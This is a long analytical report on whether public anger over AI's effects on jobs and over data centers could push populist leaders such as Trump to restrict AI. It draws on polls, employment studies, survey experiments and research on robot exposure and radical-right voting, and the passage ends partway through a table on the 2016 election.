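# Public backlash against AI and whether it would turn populist leaders against the technology

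## What would count as a disruption, and what would count as a reversal?

Populism is a style of politics in which a leader claims to speak for ordinary people against a self-serving elite. It can be left-wing, as with Senator Bernie Sanders, or right-wing, as with Donald Trump. The term is broader than "radical right", which refers to parties that combine nationalism, opposition to immigration and anti-elite appeals.

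Artificial intelligence (AI) has put some populists in an odd position. Trump wants American companies to build AI quickly. The best-known heads of those companies, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, are billionaires, and many of the people Trump claims to speak for dislike what the companies are doing. In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of Americans, and 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data center (a large computing facility that AI runs on) in their community (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*). Among voters, 46% have negative feelings about AI itself and 26% have positive ones, according to McGuire's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Coming AI Backlash*.

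Trump's movement has argued about AI since at least May 2025. That month Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, told his podcast audience to expect mass unemployment among people under 30 unless the country got ahead of the problem, according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act*. By September 2026 Bannon and Sanders both opposed AI, while Trump supported it.

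A populist could take either side on AI. Vice President JD Vance has called the AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" for regulatory capture, meaning rules that an industry shapes to its own benefit. In this view, the elite are the ones asking for limits, so a leader can defend fast AI development in populist terms. It is therefore not obvious that a wave of job losses would push such a leader to change sides, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a change.

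### The four parts of a pro-technology stance

A pro-technology stance is a leader's support for rapid AI development. It has four parts, and a leader can change one without changing the others.

Speech is the easiest to observe and change. Regulation covers the rules that AI companies must follow and the rules that stop lower levels of government from writing their own. Public money and infrastructure covers subsidies, land, electricity and permits, especially for data centers. Protection of workers covers retraining, income support and limits on replacing people with software. Worker protection fits least well, because a government can protect workers extensively without slowing AI.

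In Washington, rhetoric about AI has already been a misleading guide to policy. In February 2025 Vance promised, "We will always center American workers in our AI policy." Three months later House Republicans passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, including any that shielded workers from AI. Policy can also be more cautious than rhetoric. A June 2026 executive order directed national-security agencies to develop benchmarks for the hacking abilities of advanced models, yet by September Trump was writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

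### Six responses to a backlash

A leader who faces anger about AI has roughly six options.

Denial means rejecting the complaint, as Trump did when he called data centers a "Golden Goose" and warned that towns that resist them will end up poor.

A leader can redirect the anger by blaming someone else, such as immigrants, a foreign rival or the critics. Trump did this when he wrote of a conspiracy against AI and data centers and criticized Amodei by name.

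A leader makes a concession by easing one complaint about AI while continuing to support its development. In its March 2026 national AI framework, for example, the White House backed federal child safety measures and sought to override state regulation.

Compensation gives payments, insurance or services to people harmed by a change that goes ahead anyway. In the United States this is still a proposal. McGuire recommends income support for displaced workers and taxes that capture part of the gains from AI.

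A leader who leaves the decision to local government can praise the technology and avoid the fight over where it goes. For example, a president could promote data centers but let each county decide whether to allow them. The House bill of 2025 went in the opposite direction.

Restriction limits the development or use of AI. For example, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national halt to data center construction until strong regulations are in place.

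A reversal is a change from promoting AI to restricting its development or use. The moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez support is not a reversal for them, because they were not promoting AI before, but it would be a full reversal if Trump adopted it.

Some cases are borderline. A child-safety law restricts one use of AI but doesn't limit the development of more powerful systems, so it counts as a concession. Local vetoes are harder to classify. If enough counties refused data centers, construction could slow almost as much as it would under a moratorium, even though the president had not changed position. That would matter a great deal to the industry, but it would be little evidence of whether populist leaders give in to public pressure.

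A restriction on AI counts as evidence that disruption turns populists against the technology only if public anger helped to cause it. A government may instead restrict a model because it fears hackers or a foreign army, or because the industry asked for rules. In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk all argued for stronger safety measures, and Gil Luria, a technology analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that regulation can only benefit the large laboratories, since they can afford the lawyers and compliance staff. A leader who adopted rules at the industry's request would be restricting AI without yielding to a backlash.

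### How far disruption had come by December 2026

A politically important disruption is large, visible harm to jobs, incomes or communities that people connect with AI. Even large harm will not produce anger at AI if people don't notice it or wrongly attribute it to something else.

The American job market as a whole shows no harm of that size. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Unemployment at 4.0% and falling is unlikely to set off a backlash.

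The unemployment rate makes the economy look somewhat better than it is. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, pointed out that the rate fell in November because people left the labor force (those working or looking for work). The same was true over the year as a whole, when the number of unemployed people fell by about 913,000 but the labor force shrank by about 1,036,000 and the number of people with jobs fell by 123,000. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year.

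The Bureau's other numbers give little support to the idea that AI pushed those people out of the labor force. The share of adults in the labor force fell from 62.5% to 61.8% over the year, but it has barely moved since January, whereas a steadily spreading technology would be expected to keep lowering it. Discouraged workers, who have stopped searching because they believe there are no jobs for them, numbered only 328,000 in November. Among people aged 25 and over with a university degree, who do the office work that AI systems handle best, unemployment fell from 2.9% to 2.4%.

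Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, used payroll records from ADP to follow American employment from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026. They sorted occupations by exposure to automation, meaning how much of the work machines or software can do. They found no widespread displacement across the economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed ones. That gap had been 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

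That 19% is the gap between two groups of young workers, not a 19% loss of jobs. Employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. If both groups start at 100, the exposed group ends at 89 and the other at 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

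It is less certain that AI caused the gap. The evidence for this is that the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates. Employment has also declined mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, while it is flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers. The evidence against is that the gap shrinks once the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and decline to estimate how much of the gap is due to AI.

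U.S. government records point the same way. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, tracks the employment of early-career workers, aged 22 to 24, in combinations of industry and state ranked by exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, their employment fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Hiring dropped immediately, which slightly weakens the case that AI was the cause, since few employers can have reorganized their work around a chatbot within months of its release.

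French data resemble American data. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations where AI can most easily perform or assist with the tasks. The bank estimates that there are 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. But fewer contracts are also ending, and firms that report intensive use of AI do not differ significantly from others in total employment.

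Canada is the exception. Its national statistics agency, Statistics Canada, found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially cut hiring or increased job separations, which include layoffs and resignations. *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (CityNews, 2026) reports that hiring rates for workers aged 15 to 29 fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI than in jobs more open to replacement by it. Between the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026, the rate fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in the first group and from 3.2% to 3.0% in the second. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the agency's study, listed American tariffs, swings in immigration and rapid population growth as other possible causes.

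Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. The Canadian figures cover ages 15 to 29, a range wide enough to dilute an effect confined to people's first jobs after university. They also come from a household survey, and the American gap is smaller in household surveys too. On current evidence, AI has probably reduced hiring of young workers in some office occupations in the United States and France, though nobody has established by how much. Researchers have not yet detected a reduction in total employment anywhere.

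Where this evidence shows an effect, it comes through jobs that employers never fill, with little sign of extra layoffs. Researchers at the Bank of Canada saw the same pattern in the higher risk of unemployment that workers in exposed occupations have faced since 2019. This matters for politics because a factory closure produces a crowd of people who lost their jobs on the same day for the same reason, while a graduate whose applications go unanswered cannot tell whether the reason is AI, a weak economy or a stronger candidate.

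The fears are much larger than the measured losses. Amodei's warning about half of entry-level white-collar jobs was a forecast, as was Altman's remark, quoted by McGuire, that "whole categories of jobs" will disappear. McGuire expects AI policy to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, reasoning that the abilities of the best models double about every four months and will therefore be some 250 times greater by then. The arithmetic is sound (eight doublings make 256), but it applies only to what models can do, and how quickly employers act on that is a separate matter. Unemployment has so far been 4.0% despite very capable models, which is a reason for caution about the date.

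Harm to communities would count as a disruption even without job losses. People can see a data center being built, and they know what it is for. In the United States, AI already comes closer to meeting this part of the definition than any other.

### From disruption to a leader's response

For a disruption to turn a populist leader against AI, people have to become afraid for their jobs or towns and blame AI or the leader who promoted it. That blame has to change votes, and the leader has to respond to the lost votes by restricting AI, rather than with one of the five other responses available.

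Fear may be the easiest step to reach, since people already fear more damage than has occurred. Blame attribution, meaning whom or what people hold responsible for a loss, is less predictable. They could blame firms, the government, foreign trade, immigrants or the technology. If workers displaced by software blame immigrants, a radical-right leader could gain votes from disruption that he or she encouraged. Many people also have other reasons for discontent, which makes blame harder to trace. Rainey reported that hourly wages grew by 3% over a year in which prices rose by 3.7%.

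Votes depend on an issue's salience, meaning how much it weighs in people's choices, and not only on their opinion of it. When McGuire wrote, in the months after the March 2026 framework, AI was unpopular but did not appear on Gallup's list of the most important issues to voters. The political effect also depends on who loses their jobs. Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist and Trump ally, argued in 2025 that the first victims would be college-educated Democrats, while people who work with their hands would mostly be spared. If he was right, a severe disruption under a Republican president could fall largely on the other party's supporters. The American evidence on young office workers is at least compatible with that.

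Leaders can also influence their voters. Cue-taking is the habit of adopting the position of a leader or party one already supports. Where it is strong, a leader who keeps praising AI may persuade supporters who doubt the technology before losing any of their votes.

One reason to expect fewer reversals than disruptions is that a reversal requires four further steps (fear, blame, lost votes, restriction). Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 70% chance of following from the one before. A reversal would then follow a disruption about 24% of the time, or about 66% of the time if each step had a 90% chance. A bigger and more visible shock would probably raise the odds at several steps at once, so the size of the disruption could matter more than any single step.

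## How does fear for jobs turn into political demands?

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, yet hardly any called it the country's most important problem. Fear becomes a political demand only when people want something specific from government, such as a tax or a ban, and care enough to campaign or vote for it. Several teams have run survey experiments on how fear turns into such demands. In Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026), the political economist Andrew Hall proposed a level of unemployment at which he expects large numbers of people to make them.

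### Widespread worry, little salience

In June 2026, 71% of American adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Only 5% expected more jobs. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose more, from 61% to 73%. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier.

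Americans expect AI to make the economy grow even as jobs disappear, according to *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026). Axios and the polling firm CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 adults in October and combined their views on six statements about AI into an index from 0 to 100. The index was 42, which means views were negative overall despite the expected growth.

Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Most people who expect AI to destroy jobs therefore seem to expect it to destroy other people's. Political scientists call worry about the country "sociotropic" and worry about oneself "egotropic", and the two seem to produce different demands.

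Worry about jobs has also grown while unemployment was falling. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) tracks the share of adults who are very concerned that people who want work can't find it. That share was 27% in July 2022 and was climbing steeply by early October 2026, at the end of a year in which unemployment had fallen.

Few Americans name technology or unemployment as the country's most important problem. Gallup's monthly *Most Important Problem* poll asks people to answer in their own words. In September 2026, 1% named the advance of computers and technology and 1% named unemployment, while 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Shortly before the midterm elections, voters gave the most weight to the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*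 (2026).

These numbers probably understate the political weight of AI a little, because someone who is anxious about AI may answer "the economy", and 31% of Gallup's respondents named an economic problem. But counting such answers as AI probably wouldn't raise it from 1% to a decisive issue.

Voters also have not settled on a party to trust on AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026), a survey by a progressive polling group, found that 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. Democrats led Trump and the Republicans on AI by only 32% to 23%, although 52% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

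Opinions can also change within weeks. In September, 42% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 51% unfavorably, according to Navigator Research. By early October, after Trump had hosted a summit with technology executives, 46% viewed it favorably and 45% unfavorably. Republicans, who had been evenly divided, were now 54% favorable and 39% unfavorable. It is unclear whether the summit caused the change, but people with firm convictions about AI would not have moved that far in a month.

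### What a political speech about AI does to voters

If people worry about AI but rarely vote on it, a politician might be able to motivate them to. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, with a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They ran it in October and early November 2024, just before Trump's second election.

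Before they read anything political, 66% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 24% expected it to add some. Most also knew little about the technology. When asked how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, only 24% correctly chose prediction over a fixed set of rules or a copy of the human brain.

The researchers then randomly assigned each person to read a statement by an invented politician or to read nothing. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Afterwards everyone said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, chose policies from a list of nine, and said whether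 they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition (17% the pessimistic one, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one). The table shows the effect of each statement, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
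|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

A warning about AI made people more likely to want government action, but no more willing to act themselves. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is somewhat too broad, because willingness to sign fell only among people who had read the optimistic or the balanced statement. On this evidence, a politician who attacks AI would neither lose nor gain activists.

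The optimistic statement is more relevant to a leader who promotes AI. It lowered demand for intervention and cut willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points. The fall in demand came entirely from people who were pessimistic at the start, so praise for AI calmed its critics rather than provoking them, at least when it came from an unnamed politician.

This evidence is limited. The effects were small, and when Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted. The invented politician had no party, so the experiment left out people's tendency to take cues from parties, which in real politics could strengthen a message for supporters and ruin it for everyone else. Willingness to sign a petition is also a weak measure of commitment. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one,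 but only about 3%, roughly 340 people, followed the link and did so. Of those, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one.

### Why politicians might hesitate

Battiston and colleagues think their results help explain why parties in Europe and the United States were saying little about AI in their platforms or on social media at the time of the study. Parties look for issues that divide voters into potentially loyal camps, but the statements in the study brought voters closer together. Pessimistic statements mostly moved people who had been optimistic, optimistic ones mostly moved people who had been pessimistic, and those still willing to sign a petition moved toward the balanced one.

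On this account, populist parties have little to gain from an extreme position on AI because the public is moderate. Mainstream parties, meanwhile, can't count on worry about AI to increase support for the remedies they usually offer. In the experiment, support for redistribution and regulation rose slightly and by similar amounts whichever statement people read, even the optimistic one, so fear can't have been the reason. Parties are also unsure which voters to court because nobody yet knows who will gain and who will lose from AI.

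Politics in 2026 only partly fits this account. Hall collected the AI bills that state legislators had proposed over three years and found that most dealt with immediate matters such as child safety and schools. The bills about work mainly sought to limit employee monitoring and the use of software to hire or fire people. None prepared for mass job loss, which looks like hesitation by legislators.

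Other politicians did not hesitate to make demands. Sanders was calling for a halt to data center construction, and Graham Platner, a left-wing populist running for the Senate in Maine, said in May that he would support "anything" that slowed it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar proposed funding jobs programs with a tax on AI use, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. The article also reports a poll of about 2,500 working-class voters in which 73% worried that AI would lead to job losses. Working Families Power, the progressive campaign group that commissioned the poll, has an interest in the result, but the figure is close to those from Pew and Gallup.

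One explanation is that public opinion changed after 2024. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Another is that politicians found AI issues, above all data centers, on which voters were less moderate than they are on jobs. In both cases, the hesitation that Battiston and colleagues describe would have been specific to its time.

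In the study's data, the statements drew people in most groups toward the middle, but they pushed people apart among those whose occupations are highly exposed to AI and among those neither working nor studying. A large wave of job losses would put more people in the second group and frighten many in the first, so the moderating effect might not survive it.

### When the threat is to one's own job

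A general statement about the economy is a mild threat. The statements Battiston and colleagues used did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. Anelli and colleagues (2025) made the threat more personal by showing workers videos of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, performing the core task that people in their occupation do most often. According to Battiston and colleagues' summary, the videos raised support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for classic redistribution.

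People who watch software do their work seem to want government to restrain the software rather than compensate them for the loss. If so, compensation would be a poor response to a backlash because it wouldn't address the main complaint. As with other survey experiments, reactions to a video may not predict votes, and respondents give up nothing by saying they support a tax on automation.

Restriction gets less support when people can choose from a longer list of policies that includes measures aimed at foreigners. *The Coming AI Backlash* (2025), a *Foreign Affairs* article that shares its title with McGuire's essay, describes a November 2023 survey of 6,000 Americans and Canadians. The survey used 81 scenarios in which either AI or offshoring changed employment and prices by different amounts. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and increased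 data science jobs by 25%. Each respondent read four scenarios and rated five policies from one (strong opposition) to five (strong support).

Worker retraining came first, with an average of about 4, followed by regulation and then social spending. Restrictions on immigration averaged 3.4 and restrictions on trade 3.2. Among Republicans, however, immigration restrictions averaged 4.0 and were the most popular policy. Battiston and colleagues did not include immigration or trade among their nine policies, so their experiment could not detect this kind of demand. Demand for immigration restrictions is convenient for a radical-right leader, who can meet it without acting against AI.

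The *Foreign Affairs* article also reported that almost nobody wanted to slow AI itself, but that is probably out of date. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the worries crossed party lines and that a vast majority wanted the federal government to act. The worry is still stronger among Democrats. In September, 53% of them called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans (YouGov, 2026, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*).

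Demand for regulation extends beyond workers under threat and beyond the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and had them choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. Support for regulating AI rose with how risky people thought AI was, but did not vary significantly with occupation or political ideology.

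If office workers, builders and retired people all want AI regulated to about the same degree, no group has an obvious reason to organize around the issue. On AI in the workplace, Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had no clear preference between rules made by government and rules made by the companies.

### What people want from work

Political reactions vary with what people want from a job. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. He sorts workers by their main motive. A third are "intrinsic" and value the work for its own sake, 26% are "transactional" and work mainly for pay and benefits, 23% value the community, and 17% value the status. The proportions are similar for rich and poor workers and for office and manual jobs.

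Transactional workers have the most negative view of what AI will do to politics, lean furthest left on redistribution, and are the most eager to dismantle existing political institutions. Among people who expect AI to damage jobs in their own industry, however, political pessimism and the belief that the system is "rigged" rise most steeply for workers who value purpose, community or status.

Jacobs also ran an auction in which workers named the guaranteed income, as a share of their pay, for which they would give up their jobs. One in five would keep their jobs even if offered 120% of their pay, and intrinsic workers were especially likely to refuse every offer. Status-driven workers asked for the least, a median of 60% of their pay, compared with 70% for transactional workers and 80% for intrinsic ones. Money would therefore do least for intrinsic workers, whose trust in politics also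 seems sensitive to a threat from AI. This may partly explain why Anelli and colleagues saw no rise in support for redistribution, although the two studies measured different things.

The evidence is correlational. Pessimistic people may both expect the worst from AI and think the system is rigged, with neither belief causing the other. Some of the political detail also comes from extra questions that Jacobs put only to British respondents. Populists have long used grievances like the belief that the system is rigged, and because that belief includes no demand about AI, it could help a populist who praises the technology as easily as one who attacks it. How workers exposed to automation have voted is better evidence on that point than any survey of their mood.

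### Hall's two-point threshold

Hall separates anxiety about AI from a backlash, which he defines as negative feeling plus concrete demands for punitive policies. In May 2026 he saw plenty of anxiety but no backlash. He predicted that a real populist backlash would begin if unemployment rose by at least two percentage points and the public also had a clear story that AI was to blame.

Hall derived the threshold from elections. Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. If unemployment rose by two points before the 2028 election, the Republicans could therefore lose about two points of the vote, and a loss of that size would have defeated Trump in 2024. Hall admits that the threshold is arbitrary.

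The two-point figure is also not really a threshold, because if each point of unemployment lowers the governing party's vote by about one point, nothing special happens at two. It mostly reflects how close American presidential elections are. It is a reasonable guess at when a governing party would start to fear defeat, so it helps predict what leaders do, but it is much less useful for predicting when workers will start making demands.

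There is decent evidence that public concern about a problem generally rises once people suffer real losses. Each month, Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In January 2008, 38% named an economic problem. By February 2009, during the mass layoffs of the last financial crisis, 86% did. The share of people who put the economy first can evidently more than double in about a year.

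The spring of 2020 supports the condition about blame. Unemployment rose by about ten points in one month, five times Hall's threshold, but no more than 19% of Americans named an economic problem in any of Gallup's surveys that spring. People knew that a virus was the cause, and they focused on it. People don't respond to a jump in unemployment with any particular demand unless they agree on its cause.

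Hall argues that job losses from AI could matter politically even if they fall on relatively few people. The economist George Stigler observed in 1973 that economic downturns move far more votes than the number of people directly hurt could explain. Later work by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg suggests that voters judge the national economy partly by what happens to people like themselves. A Republican plumber whose daughter can't find her first office job may therefore react to AI even though nobody can automate his own work.

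The hypothesis is weakest in relying on the unemployment rate, which can fall when people leave the labor force, as it did in the year to November 2026. If AI mainly closes entry-level openings, some young people will stay in education or stop looking for work, and the rate could stay low while the damage grows.

A two-point rise would also be large by economists' standards, taking unemployment from 4.0% to 6.0%. Hall cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists forecast 2030 unemployment of 6% if AI progressed rapidly and about 5% otherwise. On those forecasts, unemployment would barely reach the threshold this decade, even with rapid AI progress. The economists disagreed widely about the longer term, and Amodei has predicted a rate of 10% to 20% within five years.

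The story that blames AI for job losses still lacks a well-known culprit. According to Navigator Research, 83% of Americans are unfamiliar with Amodei and 65% with Altman. Musk is famous and unpopular overall, but Republicans view him favorably by a margin of 31 points. But the companies have supplied much of the story themselves. An executive who predicts that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs gives people a reason to blame the companies if those jobs disappear.

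Hall expects severe demands if both conditions are met. He lists bans on AI in particular sectors, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and taxes around ten times as high as any the companies have suggested. A leader who adopted the bans would clearly be reversing. The current preference for retraining might not last long then.

### Data centers and the threshold

The revolt against data centers began while unemployment was low. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that in May 2026 seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, and 48% strongly opposed it. By early June, Maine's legislature had approved the first statewide ban, which Governor Janet Mills vetoed (vanden Heuvel, 2026, in *The Nation*). A ban is a concrete and punitive demand, so the revolt was a backlash by Hall's definition.

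Hall had anticipated the objection and pointed to the writer Matthew Yglesias's argument that opposition to data centers owes more to NIMBYism ("not in my backyard", or resistance to construction near one's home) than to feelings about AI. Some evidence favors this view. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported a poll in which Americans had grown more concerned about AI's effect on the environment over the previous year. Opposition to data centers also has majority support among Republicans, who are much less likely than Democrats to call the risks of AI very serious. If the opposition came mainly from fear of AI, it should show the same gap between the parties.

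That is only a partial defense of the hypothesis. Whatever the motive, a president who accepted a ban on data centers would have reversed his position without any rise in unemployment. Hall's threshold is more plausible for demands to protect jobs than for backlash to AI in general. It would help to know whether people resist AI data centers more than warehouses or power plants of the same size, and whether those who fear for their jobs resist the data centers most.

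People can also act more easily on complaints about data centers than on fears about jobs. An official has to approve a data center, and neighbors can pressure that official before construction starts. A company needs no such approval to leave a junior post unfilled, so people who fear for their jobs depend more on politicians to turn that fear into a proposal, as Warren and Casar have tried to do with their tax.

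## Do workers displaced by machines vote against the leaders who promote them?

Industrial robots spread through European and American factories from the early 1990s, and economists have traced fairly well where they replaced workers. Election results since then are the best evidence of how people vote when machines threaten their jobs. People more exposed to robots in western Europe moved toward the radical right, and the most exposed counties in the United States moved toward Trump. But hardly any candidate in those elections campaigned for or against robots, so the results are better evidence of how voters respond to economic damage than of how they respond to leaders who champion a technology.

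### Robots and the radical right in western Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied how people voted in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They had to measure each voter's exposure to robots, and a voter's current job is a poor guide to that. Someone who lost a factory job to a robot and now cleans a fast-food restaurant would appear unexposed, and an unemployed person would have no job to measure.

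The researchers instead estimated which job each person would probably have had before robots spread. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the study, describes their three-step method.

1. Using labor surveys from the early 1990s, they estimated the probability that a person of a given age, gender, education and region would work in each occupation. They applied these probabilities to about 100,000 people who took part in the later European Social Survey.
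2. They multiplied each probability by a score for how easily machines could do that occupation, and added up the results. The sum is the person's vulnerability.
3. They multiplied vulnerability by the percentage growth in the country's stock of robots over the two years before the election.

Suppose a man without a degree would have had a 40% chance of being a machine operator (score 0.9) and a 60% chance of being a shop worker (score 0.5). His vulnerability is (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.66. A graduate with a 10% chance of being a machine operator and a 90% chance of being a teacher (score 0.1) has a vulnerability of 0.18. If the country's stock of robots grows by 20%, their exposures are 0.66 × 0.2 = 0.132 and 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.036. The gap is wider where firms install robots faster.

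Firms buy more robots when the economy is growing. If voters prefer mainstream parties in good times, a simple comparison will understate how much robots help the radical right. Anelli and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the suspected cause and should affect the outcome only through it. They predicted each country's exposure from the growth of robots in other European countries. Robot purchases in Germany and Sweden reflect how fast the technology is improving and should have no direct effect on how Italians vote.

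With this method, the 2019 version found that one standard deviation more exposure (roughly the typical distance between a voter and the average) raised the probability of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points. The published paper gives the same figure against a baseline of 4.8%, according to Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job*, so the probability rises by more than half, to 7.6%. Bocconi University, where the researchers work, reported the result as a gap of 3.5 points between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure.

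The effect fell to 1.3 points when the scores came from workers' own views of what new technology does to jobs, collected in 1997, instead of expert estimates. Within one country and one election, exposed people also differ from others in age, gender, education and region, and those traits predict radical-right voting for reasons unrelated to robots. When the researchers controlled for occupational class, personal values and attitudes to gay rights, the estimate fell from 2.8 to about 2.1 points. When they allowed for separate trends in each region, it barely changed. An effect of one to three points seems credible, although part of it could be a wider reaction among less educated voters that happened to coincide with the spread of robots.

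The 2019 version also sorted parties into four families by their positions on economic policy and on trade. Its estimates imply the following changes when exposure is one standard deviation higher.

| Party family | Change in the probability of voting for it |
|---|---|
| Protectionist right (includes most radical-right parties) | +2.3 points |
| Protectionist left | +0.4 points (not statistically significant) |
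| Pro-trade left | −1.4 points |
| Liberal right | −1.4 points |

The mainstream left and right each lost about half of what the protectionist parties gained. Mainstream parties governed most of these countries for most of the period, so exposed voters were mainly leaving the parties that were usually in power. Exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their national government and with democracy. This fits a vote against whoever was in charge, but it does not distinguish that motive from the attraction of nationalism.

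Researchers disagree about whether the left gains too. In the published paper, exposure also raised support for the radical left, but only about a third as much as for the radical right. In *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, Gingrich (2019) pooled 20 waves of an international survey and found that exposed workers were more likely to vote for the mainstream left as well as for right-wing populists. In *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* (Dolan, 2022), Piero Stanig said that the decline of trade unions probably helps explain why the reaction turned right, and cautioned that automation is only one of several causes of the radical right's success.

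Many of these voters had not lost a job. According to the Institute for the Future of Work, the radical right mostly wins over people who fear they are about to move down in the world, while people already in hardship tend to lose interest in politics. A supporter who switches to the main opponent hurts a governing party twice as much as one who stays home, because switching changes the margin by two votes instead of one.

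It also matters whose jobs people fear for. In survey data from 15 European countries, people who feared for their own jobs were more likely to vote for the left and less likely to vote for the populist right, while those who worried about jobs in society as a whole were more likely to vote for the populist right. Most Americans who expect AI to destroy jobs still feel secure in their own, so their worry may do little harm to a right-wing populist for now. If the European pattern holds, a disruption large enough to make them fear for their own jobs would help the left.

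### Did robots elect Trump in 2016?

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, estimated from the mix of industries in each of 722 American labor markets how many robots per thousand workers it gained between 2011 and 2015. They compared these estimates with the change in the Republican vote in 3,108 counties between Mitt Romney's candidacy in 2012 and Trump's in 2016.

Each extra robot per thousand workers was associated with a Republican gain of 2.0 points. The gain shrank to 0.5 points when the researchers compared only counties in the same state and controlled for education, race, manufacturing, Chinese imports and offshorable jobs. Their best estimate was 1.3 points, which they got by using each area's 1980 industries as an instrumental variable, since those can't reflect local economic changes shortly before the election. A second instrument, based on robots in Europe,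 was too weak to be informative in the strictest comparison.

They used the 1.3-point estimate to work out what would have happened if exposure to robots had grown more slowly. The table shows Trump's lead in percentage points in the three states that decided the election.

| Growth in exposure | Michigan | Wisconsin | Pennsylvania | Electoral votes (Trump–Clinton) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | +0.22 | +0.76 | +0.72 | 306–232 |
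| 10% lower | −0.20 | +0.66 | +0.64 | 290–248 |
| 75% lower | −2.92 | −0.05 | +0.15 | 280–258 |
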